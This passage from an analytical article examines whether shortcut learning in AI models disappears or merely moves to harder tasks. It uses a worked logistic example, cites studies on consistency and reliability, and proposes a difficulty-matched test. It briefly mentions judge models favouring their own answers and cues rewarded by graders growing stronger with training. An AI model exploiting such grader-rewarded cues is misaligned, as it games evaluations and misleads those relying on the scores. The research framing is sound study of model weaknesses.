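Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Some of these errors could come from shortcuts. A model might treat every mug of coffee as steaming, as earlier models treated every dog as four-legged. Other errors could be purely perceptual, such as failing to detect the steam, with no spurious correlation behind them.

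The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On film reviews, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' models were consistent 81% to 94% of the time, which they treat as high. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam were reliable 80.5% to 92.4% of the time, which Kelly and colleagues treat as a serious weakness. The measures differ, since consistency requires only matching answers and reliability requires correct ones. Even so, a rate of about 90% may be good enough for sorting film reviews, but not for an agent that has to complete twenty steps without a mistake.

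### Do shortcuts disappear, or move to harder tasks?

Errors may be declining because models are losing the shortcuts, or because models keep them but have become so good at certain tasks that the shortcuts rarely affect the answer. If the second explanation is right, the errors should return on tasks the models have not yet mastered.

A simplified calculation shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's understanding of the task adds s points to the right answer, and a misleading cue adds c points to the wrong one. The probability of a right answer is

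1 / (1 + e^−(s − c))

Suppose c is always 1, so the model never becomes any less inclined to follow the cue:

| Strength of understanding (s) | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |

As s rises from 1 to 4, the harm from the cue shrinks to about an eighth. By Queen and Zou's rule, the finding would have expired, even though the pull of the cue has not changed. If the same model were then given a harder task on which s was 1, the cue would again lower its score by 23 points.

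If shortcuts disappear as models improve, c should fall, and a newer model should resist misleading cues better than an older one even on tasks that are equally hard for both. If shortcuts instead move to other tasks, misleading cues should hurt both models about equally on those equally hard tasks, and new failures should keep appearing where models are only partly competent.

Several earlier results fit the view that shortcuts move rather than disappear as models improve. The reasoning model o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of simple tasks, but again did better on the common versions when the tasks were harder. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, larger models relied on planted sentence patterns no less than smaller ones did. The larger OLMo 3 model kept about as much accuracy as the smaller one when nouns were removed from the questions. Errors on Humanity's First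 Exam were concentrated in visual perception, which also fits this view if perception is where current models are weakest.

This is not strong evidence, because a model can fail a hard task for many reasons other than a shortcut. Shortcuts could also disappear in some areas but not others. Training that includes many counterexamples could lower c directly, as training networks on balanced groups of images did. Neither view explains why judges' preference for their own answers has grown. Current models are very good at writing, so a bias that had only moved to harder tasks should have become less visible on writing tasks. A cue that the grader rewards could instead become stronger with training, which would mean c had risen.

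A direct test would match difficulty to each model. Researchers could choose questions that an old model gets right 73% of the time and harder ones that a new model gets right 73% of the time, then add the same misleading cue to both sets. If both models fell to 50%, the shortcut would have moved to harder questions. If the new model fell only to 70%, the shortcut would have become much weaker. Queen and Zou held the original tests fixed, so their results can't distinguish a weaker shortcut from better understanding of the task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues included tasks of very different difficulty, but they did not design their changes to the questions to point to a wrong answer.
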